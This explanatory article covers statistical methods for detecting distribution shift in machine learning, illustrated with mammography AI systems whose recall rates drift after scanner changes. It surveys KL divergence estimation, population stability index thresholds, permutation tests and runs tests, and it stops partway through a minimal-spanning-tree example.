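# Detecting distribution shift between training and test data, and why detection fails when the test distribution is hidden

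## What changes between training and use, and what a detector can see

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a statistical model and the data the model receives in use. It is a persistent problem in machine learning because a model learns patterns from its training data that may not hold elsewhere. Most tools for detecting it come from statistics, and some are older than machine learning.

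A hospital replacing its scanner is a clear example of distribution shift. Google's mammography system marks a woman for recall, meaning a second appointment and further tests, when its cancer score passes a threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Its recall rate was 6.3% on images from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% on images from a newer Hologic machine.

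The two machines had imaged different women, so the hardware may not explain the whole gap. A Swiss comparison strengthens the evidence that hardware contributes. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine through one commercial AI product, which scores each from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machine, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips. After the researchers adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other differences among the women, Philips scores still averaged about ten points lower than the rest. With one threshold for all three machines, the product flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images and 5.0% of the Philips images, and it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had caught on the Philips machine.

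The hospital wants to know soon whether the new images differ from the old ones. Counting the model's mistakes would be the most direct check, but Kelly and colleagues had to follow women for 39 months to learn which of them had cancer. When the same team installed the system to run silently at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, they used thresholds based on data from around 2016. After about two weeks, the system's recall rate was 11.3% in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Nobody yet knew the outcomes, so the team used the recall rate as a proxy for accuracy and adjusted the threshold. They later attributed the drift to a combination of changes, including newer machines and human readers who were recalling fewer women.

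A machine's settings and software can also change while it is in use. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* covers 498 systems, most of those in the UK screening programme, and documents differing settings and software versions that changed over time. The auditors read image headers and did not measure the effect on any AI model. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated a software update by sharpening the images. This immediately shifted the balance between their model's sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy cases it passes).

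### P, Q and the samples

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible observation, such as an image or a pair of image and diagnosis. Nobody observes a distribution directly, only a sample, which is a finite number of observations from it. The training distribution is P, and the training sample is the n observations from P on which the model learned. The test distribution is Q, and the test sample is the m observations from Q that the owner has collected in use. Machine-learning practitioners also use "test" for a portion of the original data that they set aside to check the model, but that portion comes from P. The sense relevant to shift is data from the environment where the model will work, which is how Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) use the term in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

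Statisticians usually assume that the observations in a sample are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and knowing one doesn't help predict the next. In his university lecture notes, *Distribution shift*, Wong (2022) gives the usual working assumption in machine learning as i.i.d. data plus P = Q. A shift detector tests whether P and Q are equal but assumes that the data are i.i.d., which is often doubtful in a hospital. For example, one breast examination yields four mammograms of the same woman, which are not independent. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) therefore sampled and shuffled whole examinations, because a test that doesn't account for the grouping raises too many false alarms.

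### Three kinds of shift

Any difference between P and Q counts as distribution shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it as a difference between the joint distributions of the inputs x and the labels y, and they list six other names for roughly the same idea. The joint distribution can be factored as P(y|x)P(x) or P(x|y)P(y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

- Covariate shift: the inputs change while the input-to-label relation stays fixed, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) and P(y|x) = Q(y|x). An example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, is a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs and then meets cartoons.
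- Label shift: the label frequencies change while the inputs of each class stay fixed, so P(y) ≠ Q(y) and P(x|y) = Q(x|y). Wong offers a model of COVID test results, for which the share of positives rises and falls with the waves of infection.
- Concept shift: the input-to-label relation itself changes, so P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). Psychiatrists revise their diagnostic criteria, and the same symptoms now earn a different diagnosis.

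These definitions overlap. If cancer becomes more common, an ambiguous shadow on a mammogram is more likely to be cancer, so label shift usually changes P(y|x) as well. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate label shift from concept shift by adding a condition. When the inputs determine the label, they call a change concept shift only if the input frequencies stay the same. When the label causes the inputs, they call it concept shift only if the label frequencies stay the same.

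Sources classify the change caused by the new scanner differently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanner differences under covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses a narrower term, acquisition shift, for cases where the anatomy is the same but the image of it differs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues class medical diagnosis among the problems where the label causes the inputs. Applied strictly, their definitions make it concept shift when a scanner alters the images of both sick and healthy women without changing how common cancer is. The classification matters in practice because calling a scanner change covariate shift assumes that a given image carries the same probability of cancer whichever machine took it, and unlabelled images cannot confirm that.

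### A test, worked on the standard example

All the calculations from here on use the same example. Each observation is a single number, such as the rescaled brightness of an image. P is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and Q is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The two distributions overlap heavily. Half of Q lies below 0.5, and so does 69% of P.

Suppose the training sample is so large that the owner effectively knows P, and that 25 new observations average 0.4. The null hypothesis is that the new observations also come from P. If it is true, the average of 25 observations is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√25 = 0.2, so 0.4 is two standard deviations above the mean. The probability of an average at least that high is 2.3%. This is the p-value, the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

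The p-value calculation assumes that nothing has changed, so it cannot measure how likely that is. People often misread the p-value as that probability, and Wong words the question behind such tests in much the same way. The owner would need to know how often shifts happen to work out the probability that nothing has changed.

To get a detector out of this, the owner fixes a false-alarm rate in advance, written alpha, and announces a shift whenever the p-value is at or below it. With alpha at 0.05 and 25 observations, the alarm goes off when the average exceeds 1.645 × 0.2, or about 0.33. When nothing has changed, this happens 5% of the time. When the observations really come from Q, their average scatters around 0.5 and exceeds 0.33 about 80% of the time. This second probability, of announcing a shift when there is one, is the power. For m observations it works out as

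$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(0.5\sqrt{m} - 1.645\right),$$

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. Ten observations give a power of 47%, so a silent detector at that size is weak evidence of safety. Fifty give 97%.

A detector can reach a power of 100% by always raising an alarm, or avoid all false alarms by never raising one. A detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random one time in twenty has an alpha of 0.05, but its power is also 5%, so it is worthless. Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms also reduces power. With the same 25 observations, an alpha of 0.01 cuts the power to 57%, and an alpha of 0.20 raises it to 95%. How far to trust an alarm depends on both alpha and power. If one batch in a hundred has shifted, a detector with an alpha of 0.05 and a power of 80% raises about six false alarms for every true one.

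The calculation so far has assumed that the owner knows P exactly and knows that any shift will be upwards. Both assumptions raise the power. If the owner must test for a drop as well as a rise, the power is 71% at the same alpha. If the owner knows the direction but has only 25 training observations, the test must allow for chance variation in both averages, and the power is 55%.

*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) treats shift detection as this kind of hypothesis testing, with the aim of monitoring medical AI products after release. With images, power also depends on what the detector compares. In 2024 experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, a detector that compared the diagnostic model's outputs caught only 25% of scanner shifts in mammography from 250 examinations, while detectors that compared trained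 summaries of the images caught at least 80%. On chest X-rays, the output-based detector caught fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women, little better than the random alarm. It did best on changes in how common the disease was, as one might expect, since those directly affect what the model predicts. A power figure for a detector should therefore be reported with the sample size and the particular shift tested.

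### One odd input is not a shift

Judging whether a single input is unusual is a different task, usually called anomaly detection or out-of-distribution detection. In the standard example, an observation above 3 is rare under P, with a probability of about one in 740, but a sample of 10,000 from P will contain about 13 or 14 of them without any shift. Conversely, a sample from Q can consist entirely of values that would be ordinary under P, so that the shift is detectable only from their average. With a single observation, the test above has a power of 13%.

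Google's mammography system checks each input individually and excludes, for example, examinations with missing views and images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. Images from a new machine could each pass every check and still, as a group, raise the recall rate. A hospital can send one unusual examination to a second human reader, but a shifted population needs a new threshold or, if the change is large, a retrained model.

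### Four observation settings

What an owner can find out depends on what arrives from Q.

| What the owner has besides the training sample | In the hospital | Question open to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled test sample | Images from the new scanner with confirmed diagnoses, perhaps years later | Do the inputs, the labels or the relation between them differ? Does the model make more mistakes? |
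| An unlabelled test sample | The first few weeks of images | Do the inputs, or the model's outputs on them, differ? |
| A stream | Images one after another, before and after the change | Has the distribution changed yet, and if so, when? |
| No test data | The archive, before the new scanner arrives | How would the model do under shifts that the owner can imagine? |

Having labels makes the most questions answerable, but answering them still takes a lot of data. The London deployment included 9,266 examinations and found 73 cancers, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points in any one subgroup of women takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

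Without labels, the owner can instead compare inputs or outputs with a reference sample. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, names equipment changes as a known cause of drift and suggests that a hospital record the characteristics of its images when it accepts a model, then watch for departures from that baseline. This comparison can miss concept shift entirely, because the labels can change while the images stay the same.

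In a stream, the false-alarm rate needs a new definition because the test is repeated. An owner who runs a fresh test every day with alpha at 0.05 should expect a false alarm about every twenty days. The natural measures are the expected number of observations before a false alarm, called the average run length, and the number between the change and the alarm, called the detection delay. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) reports both for unlabelled tissue scans, where the change was a switch from three familiar hospitals to a fourth. On average, the detector ran for 4,949 scans before a false alarm, close to the target of 5,000, and raised the alarm 52.8 scans after a real change. Streams may also include labels, which often arrive late. For example, a share-price forecaster learns by the evening whether the morning's prediction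 was right.

The owner with no test data can still try the model on sharpened, darkened or otherwise altered copies of the archive. That measures how fragile the model is to those changes, but the owner can't learn from the archive alone whether the scanner on order will produce different images.

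## Kullback-Leibler divergence and the difficulty of estimating it

The test in the standard example compares averages, so it would miss a change that leaves the average alone, such as a scanner that darkens the dark parts of an image and brightens the bright ones. A divergence covers every kind of change: it is a number that is zero when P and Q are equal and positive when they differ in any way. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the best-known one in 1951. For a finite list of categories, with probability p_i in training and q_i in use, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is

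$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

For continuous data, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \int q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx.$$

The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is how many times more likely an observation x is under Q than under P. Its logarithm is positive when x is more likely under Q and negative when x is more likely under P. KL(Q||P) is the average of this logarithm over observations from Q, so it measures the average evidence for a shift that one test observation provides. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

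In the standard example, the log-likelihood ratio of an observation x works out as 0.5x − 0.125. Observations from Q average 0.5, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.125 = \frac{0.5^2}{2} = 0.125 \text{ nats}.$$

The log-likelihood ratios of independent observations add. For the 25 observations that averaged 0.4, the total is 25 × 0.075 = 1.875, which makes them about 6.5 times more likely under Q than under P. A sequential test updates this total as data arrive. For two normal distributions with variance 1, the divergence is half the squared difference between the means, so a shift half as large provides a quarter as much evidence per observation on average.

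### Stein's lemma

The divergence matters for detection because it limits how fast the chance of missing a shift can fall. Suppose that the owner knows both P and Q, fixes the false-alarm rate alpha, and uses the best possible test on m observations. Write β for the probability of a miss, which is one minus the power. Then, as m grows,

$$\frac{1}{m}\ln\beta \;\to\; -\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

so β shrinks roughly like e to the power −m KL(P||Q). This is Stein's lemma. Burnashev (2022), in *On Stein's lemma in hypotheses testing in general non-asymptotic case*, traces the name to an unpublished paper by C. Stein that both Kullback and the statistician Herman Chernoff credited. The limit is the same for any fixed alpha, as *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) states it.

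P comes first here, the reverse of the usual order. A miss occurs when data from Q look like a typical sample from P, and KL(P||Q) determines how quickly the probability of this falls as the sample grows. If the owner fixes the miss rate instead, the false alarm rate can fall at a speed set by KL(Q||P). Both divergences are 0.125 in the standard example.

The lemma gives the long-run rate at which the miss probability falls, so it is a poor guide to the miss probability at a particular sample size. With 100 observations and an alpha of 0.05, that rate suggests a miss probability of e^−12.5, or about four in a million, but the true miss probability in the standard example is about four in ten thousand. Burnashev proves bounds that hold at every sample size, and with 100 observations the best achievable miss probability lies between 0.0000016 and 0.014. An owner planning how many images to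 collect is better off with an exact power formula when one exists. The lemma is more useful for comparing shifts, since a shift with a quarter of the divergence takes about four times as many observations to detect.

### A category that training never contained

The order of P and Q can make a drastic difference. Suppose an archive of mammograms comes from three makes of scanner in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The hospital then buys a fourth make, and the new images divide 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The fourth make contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0) to KL(Q||P), which is infinite. In the other direction its term vanishes, because P gives it no weight, and only the change in the commonest make counts:

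$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.112.$$

The infinite value makes sense because a single image from the fourth make proves that the distribution has changed, since P cannot produce one. The finite value also makes sense, because the owner has to wait for such an image. A detector that raises the alarm at the first one never gives a false alarm, but it misses the shift with probability 0.9^m after m images, which is 7% after 25. That probability falls exponentially at a rate of 0.105 per image, slightly below the maximum of 0.112 given by Stein's lemma. Because the divergence is infinite, a plan that covers only a KL ball, the set of distributions Q whose divergence from P stays below some limit, leaves out the fourth make however large the limit is.

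### Total variation, Jensen-Shannon and the population stability index

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences |q_i − p_i|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, so the power of a test on a single observation cannot exceed alpha by more than the total variation. One minus the total variation is the overlap of the two distributions. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends the overlap to banks because staff without statistical training can understand it. The square of the total variation never exceeds the KL divergence, so a large total variation guarantees a large KL divergence. A large KL divergence does not guarantee a large total variation, as the fourth scanner shows.

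The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing P and Q with their equal mixture M, which gives positive probability to every outcome that either can produce. It is the average of KL(P||M) and KL(Q||M). It is symmetric in P and Q and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693.

Banks monitor credit models with the population stability index (PSI), which is KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P), usually computed on binned data. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace its name and usual thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. The bank does nothing if the PSI is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2.

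| Measure | Standard example | Four makes of scanner | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of Q from P | 0.125 | infinite | infinite |
| KL divergence of P from Q | 0.125 | 0.112 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.197 | 0.100 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.693 |
| Population stability index | 0.250 | infinite | infinite |

The measures rank the two shifts differently. Total variation is about twice as large for the standard example as for the scanner mix, but Jensen-Shannon is larger for the scanner mix because it gives more weight to a new category. The standard example lies exactly on Lewis's upper threshold. Sorting it into ten bins of equal training probability lowers the index to 0.24, which warrants investigation under Lewis's rule but counts as a significant change under the rule in *Metric Hub*.

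### Three ways to estimate the divergence from samples

So far P and Q have been known. In practice the owner must estimate the divergence from the two samples.

The simplest method is for the owner to divide the range of the data into bins, count the share of each sample in each bin, and put the shares into the formula. Binning discards some information. With ten bins of equal training probability, the standard example has a divergence of 0.118 instead of 0.125, even if the owner knows every share exactly. A worse problem is that the estimate is infinite if any test observation falls in a bin with no training observations, even when P gives that bin a small positive probability. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, point out that this has some chance of happening at any sample size, which makes the average error of this method infinite.

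The usual repair is to add a small made-up count c to every bin of the training sample. With k bins and N_i training observations in bin i, the estimate of p_i becomes (N_i + c)/(n + kc). This is Laplace's estimator when c = 1 and Krichevsky and Trofimov's when c = 1/2 (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025, *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*). The choice of c hardly matters for a full bin, but it can largely determine the estimate when a bin is empty. Suppose an archive of 1,000 images splits 500, 300, 200 and 0 among the four makes, and the test shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The estimated divergence is 0.37 with c = 1 and 0.44 with c = 1/2, while the true value is infinite. Van der Hoeven and colleagues limit the distortion by adding nothing to categories that already have plenty of observations.

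Nearest neighbours avoid bins altogether. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, analyse an estimator that measures two distances for each test observation. One, ε_i, is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test observations. The other, ν_i, is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training sample. If the training neighbours are further away, the training data are thinner at that point. In d dimensions the volume around a point grows as the d-th power of the distance, so the estimate is

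$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{d}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\frac{\nu_i}{\epsilon_i} + \ln\frac{n}{m-1}.$$

The last term corrects for unequal sample sizes. If both samples are large and equal in size, and the training neighbour is twice as far away as the test neighbour, the estimated likelihood ratio at that point is 2 in one dimension and 4 in two. Zhao and Lai show that for smooth distributions with tails like the normal's, ignoring a logarithmic factor, the systematic error shrinks at least as fast as the smaller sample size to the power −2/(d+2), where d is the number of dimensions. Halving that bound takes about three times as much data in one dimension and 64 times as much in ten. They also prove that no other method can do much better under the same conditions. A mammogram has millions of pixels, so nobody could use the estimator on raw images.

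A third approach turns the problem into prediction. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) presents the DetectShift method, which takes this approach.

1. Mark each observation as "training" or "test" according to where it came from, mix the two samples, and split the mixture into two parts.
2. On one part, train a classifier that gives the probability that an observation came from the test sample.
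3. Convert that probability into odds and multiply by the ratio of training to test observations in that part. The result estimates the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x).
4. Average the logarithm of this ratio over the test observations in the other part. The average estimates KL(Q||P).

If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives an image a 60% chance of coming from the test sample, the estimated ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the image contributes ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 to the average. If the classifier cannot tell the two samples apart, every ratio is close to 1 and the estimate is close to zero.

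When labels are available, the method can also divide a shift into parts, because the KL divergence of the inputs and labels together obeys

$$\mathrm{KL}_{x,y} = \mathrm{KL}_{x} + \mathrm{KL}_{y|x} = \mathrm{KL}_{y} + \mathrm{KL}_{x|y}.$$

The owner trains one classifier on the inputs alone and another on both inputs and labels, and the difference between the two estimates measures concept shift. Maia Polo and colleagues did this with Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, where the label was whether a consumer would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the following three months. The divergence of the inputs grew from the start. From February 2020, when the three-month label periods began to include the pandemic, changes in the labels and in their relation to the inputs made up a larger share of the total. The researchers suspect that longer payment terms and lower interest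 rates were responsible, but did not test this.

They also tried DetectShift on normal data from the same family as the standard example, using logistic regression as the classifier. Its power was near 5% with no shift and rose towards 100% as the shift grew. These data favour the method because the log-likelihood ratio is linear in x, which is the form that logistic regression fits. In a harder trial, one coordinate shifted by 0.24 and the others contained only noise. DetectShift did about as well with 400 coordinates as a binned estimate of total variation did with four. Without the added noise coordinates, its power was similar to that of established tests, including one based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure common in work on images.

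### No estimator works for every pair of distributions

Better estimators cannot remove the difficulty with rare categories. Bu and colleagues proved that every estimator has an infinite worst-case average squared error, whatever the sample sizes m and n, even with only two categories. No estimator is therefore consistent over all pairs of discrete distributions, meaning that no sample size guarantees a small error for every pair.

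Their proof constructs two pairs of distributions that look the same in the data but have very different divergences. There are two categories, A and B, and the test distribution always gives each a probability of one half. The training distribution gives A a probability of either 1/(2s) or e^(−s), for some large number s. Suppose s is 10,000 and the owner has 1,000 training observations. If the probability of A is 1/20,000, a training sample contains no A 95% of the time. If it is e^(−10,000), the sample practically never contains one. So the owner usually sees 1,000 Bs and can't tell which training distribution produced them. Yet KL(Q||P) is about 4.3 for one and about 4,999 for the other, so any estimate from that sample is wrong by at least about 2,500 for one of the two. A larger training sample doesn't help, because a larger s makes the two distributions indistinguishable again and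 moves the divergences further apart.

Despite the theorem, counting eventually converges on the right divergence for any particular pair of distributions with a finite divergence and a fixed number of categories, but the owner cannot know in advance how much data that will take. The shift in this example is still easy to detect. Half of the test observations fall in a category that none of the 1,000 training observations reached, so even a small test sample would reveal the shift. The owner can be certain that the distribution has changed without knowing whether the divergence is 4 or 5,000.

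Without a restriction such as smoothness, no estimator works uniformly for continuous distributions either. Zhao and Lai note that a density can be a staircase with arbitrarily narrow steps, too fine for a given sample to resolve.

For discrete data, the restriction that helps is a limit on the density ratio. Suppose that no category is more than u times as common in use as in training, so that q_i/p_i ≤ u for all S categories. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, worked out how much data is then enough:

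$$m \gg \frac{S}{\ln S} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \gg \frac{S\,u}{\ln S},$$

where ≫ means "grows faster than". If either sample fails to outgrow its bound, the worst-case error of every estimator stays above some positive level. With 1,000 categories and a u of 50, the right-hand sides are about 145 test observations and 7,200 training observations. These figures only indicate the scale, since the theorem leaves constant factors open. The training sample has to be larger by the factor u because a category that is u times rarer in training takes u times as many observations to turn up equally often.

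Plain counting, with a correction for empty categories, needs more samples. m has to grow faster than S, and n faster than Su, which are 1,000 and 50,000 in the same example. The method of Han and colleagues needs fewer because it handles rare categories differently. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so a small error in a small probability becomes a large error in the divergence. In that region, they replace the part of the formula that causes this with a polynomial, which they can estimate from counts without systematic error.

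The limit u is an assumption that no one can confirm from the samples, just as no one can tell from 1,000 Bs how rare A is. No limit holds once a make of scanner appears that the archive lacks. An owner who cannot defend a value of u can choose a measure that doesn't divide by p_i, such as the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. Han and colleagues show that estimating it requires only that m and n both be well above S/ln S, with no limit on the ratio.

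### From a divergence to a test

Even with a good estimate, the owner still needs a way to decide whether to raise an alarm. Two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical shares in every bin, so the estimated divergence is usually positive even when nothing has changed. Potgieter and colleagues treat the training shares as known and use the fact that, without a shift, the sample size times the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The mean of that distribution is the number of bins minus one, so with ten bins and 50 test observations, the PSI averages about 0.18 when there is no shift, well above the level at which Lewis's rule calls for an investigation.

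They also simulated how often the index reaches 0.25, the level for rebuilding a model, with ten bins:

| Test observations | No shift | Shift with a true index of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | below 0.01% | 4.3% |
| 500 | below 0.01% | 0.03% |

Potgieter and colleagues count the low figures in the last column as failures. That is debatable, since an index of 0.1 is below the 0.25 threshold and a large sample just measures it accurately. The no-shift column is harder to defend, because a bank that applies the same threshold to every portfolio gets false-alarm rates ranging from 24% to almost zero without having chosen them.

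The owner needs a threshold that matches a chosen alpha. If the training sample is so large that its shares are practically exact, simulation can supply one. Du Pisanie and colleagues draw many artificial samples of size m from the training shares, compute the index for each, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. When the training sample is also subject to chance, a permutation test does the job without any knowledge of P:

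1. Compute the statistic, for example an estimated KL divergence, on the real training and test samples. Call it T.
2. Pool all n + m observations and shuffle them. Label m of them "test" at random and the rest "training".
3. Compute the same statistic on the shuffled samples.
4. Repeat the shuffling B times, and count how many of the shuffled values are at least as large as T.
5. Add one to the count and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

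With 99 shuffles and an alpha of 0.05, the test raises an alarm when at most four shuffled values equal or exceed T. If the distribution has not changed, the real labels are as arbitrary as the shuffled ones, so T is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 values and has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five. This holds for any sample size and any P if the observations are i.i.d.

Suppose the training values are −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the test values are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. Let the statistic be the test average minus the training average. There are 20 ways to split the six values into a training group and a test group of three each, and the real split gives the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05.

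The false-alarm guarantee does not depend on the quality of the estimate. DetectShift trains its classifier once and then shuffles only the labels in the part of the data that the classifier has not seen. Maia Polo and colleagues emphasise that a bad classifier reduces the test's power but causes no extra false alarms. To test whether the inputs of each class have changed, DetectShift shuffles within each class. The guarantee is weaker for its concept shift test, which replaces the real test labels with labels drawn from an estimated model of how labels depend on inputs. Errors in that model can push the false-alarm rate above alpha.

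With very large samples, a valid test flags shifts too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, a standard test yields a p-value of 0.15%, although the PSI is only 0.0001. Potgieter and colleagues address this by testing the null hypothesis that no category's share has moved by more than a limit the bank chooses, such as five percentage points. The test then flags a shift only when the data are hard to reconcile with that hypothesis.

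## The Wald-Wolfowitz runs test and its extension to many dimensions

The permutation test works with any statistic, so the owner still has to choose one. One of the oldest choices needs no bins, densities or classifier, only the order of the observations. Wald and Wolfowitz (1940), in *On a Test Whether Two Samples are from the Same Population*, proposed it for observations that are single numbers:

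1. Pool the n training observations and the m test observations, and sort all N = n + m of them from smallest to largest.
2. Replace each observation with the letter P if it came from the training sample and Q if it came from the test sample.
3. Count the runs. A run is an unbroken stretch of one letter.
4. Raise the alarm if there are too few runs.

If the distribution has not changed, the letters are independent of the values, so every ordering of the letters is equally likely. Well-mixed letters form many short runs. A shift concentrates the test observations in some parts of the range, which produces fewer, longer runs.

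Without a shift, two neighbours in the sorted list have different letters with probability 2mn/(N(N − 1)). There are N − 1 pairs of neighbours, and every change of letter starts a new run, so the number of runs U has mean and variance

$$\mathrm{E}[U] = \frac{2mn}{m+n} + 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[U] = \frac{2mn\,(2mn-m-n)}{(m+n)^2\,(m+n-1)}.$$

With 10 training and 10 test observations, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is about 2.18. Suppose the sorted letters are

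PPPP Q PPP QQQ PPP QQQQQQ

with spaces added between the runs. There are 6 runs. Of the 184,756 possible orderings, 3,422 have 6 runs or fewer, so the exact one-sided p-value is about 0.019. Seven runs would give 0.051. At an alpha of 0.05, the owner therefore has to put the threshold at 6 runs, and the actual false-alarm rate is 1.9%.

None of this depends on P, as long as the data are continuous. Real measurements often contain ties, for example when a scanner rounds brightness to whole numbers. The count then depends on how the owner orders equal values. The Python library statsmodels runs the test twice, once with each sample's tied values first, and reports the higher p-value.

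The name "Wald-Wolfowitz" can cause confusion because Wald and Wolfowitz also published a test for randomness in a single sequence in 1943 and proved a theorem about sequential tests in 1948. *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures* (2025) distinguishes the 1943 test from the two-sample test.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Mann-Whitney

Two other classical tests use the same sorted list. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of each sample at or below x, for every value x. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the sequence above, the first eight observations include 7 of the 10 training observations and only 1 of the 10 test observations, so the largest gap is 0.6, with an exact p-value of 0.052.

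The Mann-Whitney test pairs every test observation with every training observation and counts the pairs in which the test observation is higher. Here that happens in 85 of 100 pairs, where 50 would be expected without a shift, and the two-sided p-value is below 0.01. This sequence suits the Mann-Whitney test, because the test observations are mostly at the top. A different one reverses the result:

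QQQ PPPPP QQQQ PPPPP QQQ

Test observations are higher in 50 of the 100 pairs, so the Mann-Whitney test does not detect a shift. The largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is 0.3, which has a p-value of 0.79. But there are only 5 runs, which gives a p-value of 0.0045 in the runs test. A software update that pushes brightness towards a few preferred levels could produce a pattern like this.

| Test | Statistic | No shift | Standard example | Weak or blind when |
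|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney | Chance that a test observation exceeds a training one | 50% | 63.8% | The spread changes around a fixed centre |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Largest gap between the shares at or below a value | 0 | 0.197 | Excesses and shortages alternate along the range |
| Runs | Chance that two neighbours come from different samples | 50% | 47.1% | The samples overlap smoothly, as after a small shift of the mean |

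The figures are large-sample limits, and those for the runs test assume samples of equal size. With enough data, the runs and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detect any difference between two continuous distributions. More data does not help the Mann-Whitney test detect a difference that leaves the chance in its row at 50%.

The runs test does badly on the standard example because a shift of the mean leaves the two samples well mixed almost everywhere. If the samples are equally large, about 53% of the observations near 0.5 come from Q, so two neighbours there come from different samples with probability 2 × 0.53 × 0.47, or 49.8%, compared with 50% without a shift. Even near 2, where 71% of the observations come from Q, the probability only falls to 41.5%, and few observations lie that far out. In general, if the share from Q is ½ + e, the probability is ½ − 2e², so a small imbalance barely changes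 it.

Averaged over the whole range, the probability is 47.1%. The owner needs roughly 900 observations in each sample to detect that drop with 80% power at an alpha of 0.05, whereas a comparison of the two averages needs about 50. With 25 observations in each sample, comparing averages has a power of 55%, and the runs test has around 10%. Halving the shift multiplies the required sample size by 4 for the comparison of averages and by about 16 for the runs test.

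The runs test is more competitive when the spread changes. If the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation doubles, the chance of mixed neighbours drops to 42.0%, and roughly 120 observations per sample are enough. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for this change is 0.161, smaller than in the standard example. That fits a 1997 comparison by Magel and Wibowo, which found the runs test more powerful than Kolmogorov-Smirnov when the locations differ little and the variances differ a lot, according to *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds* (2020).

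### From a sorted list to a tree

All three tests need a sorted list, but points in two or more dimensions have no natural order. Friedman and Rafsky (1979), in *Multivariate Generalizations of the Wald-Wolfowitz and Smirnov Two-Sample Tests*, replaced the list with a minimal spanning tree, the set of links, called edges, that connects all the pooled points with the smallest total length. Their statistic is the number of edges that join a training point to a test point. The test flags a shift when there are too few of these edges, because this means that most edges join points from the same sample.

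Take six points on a map, with coordinates in kilometres. The training points are A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0) and C at (0, 3). The test points are D at (7, 0), E at (8, 0) and F at (7, 4). To build the tree, add the shortest available edge again and again, skipping any that would close a loop:

- D–E, 1 km, joins two test points.
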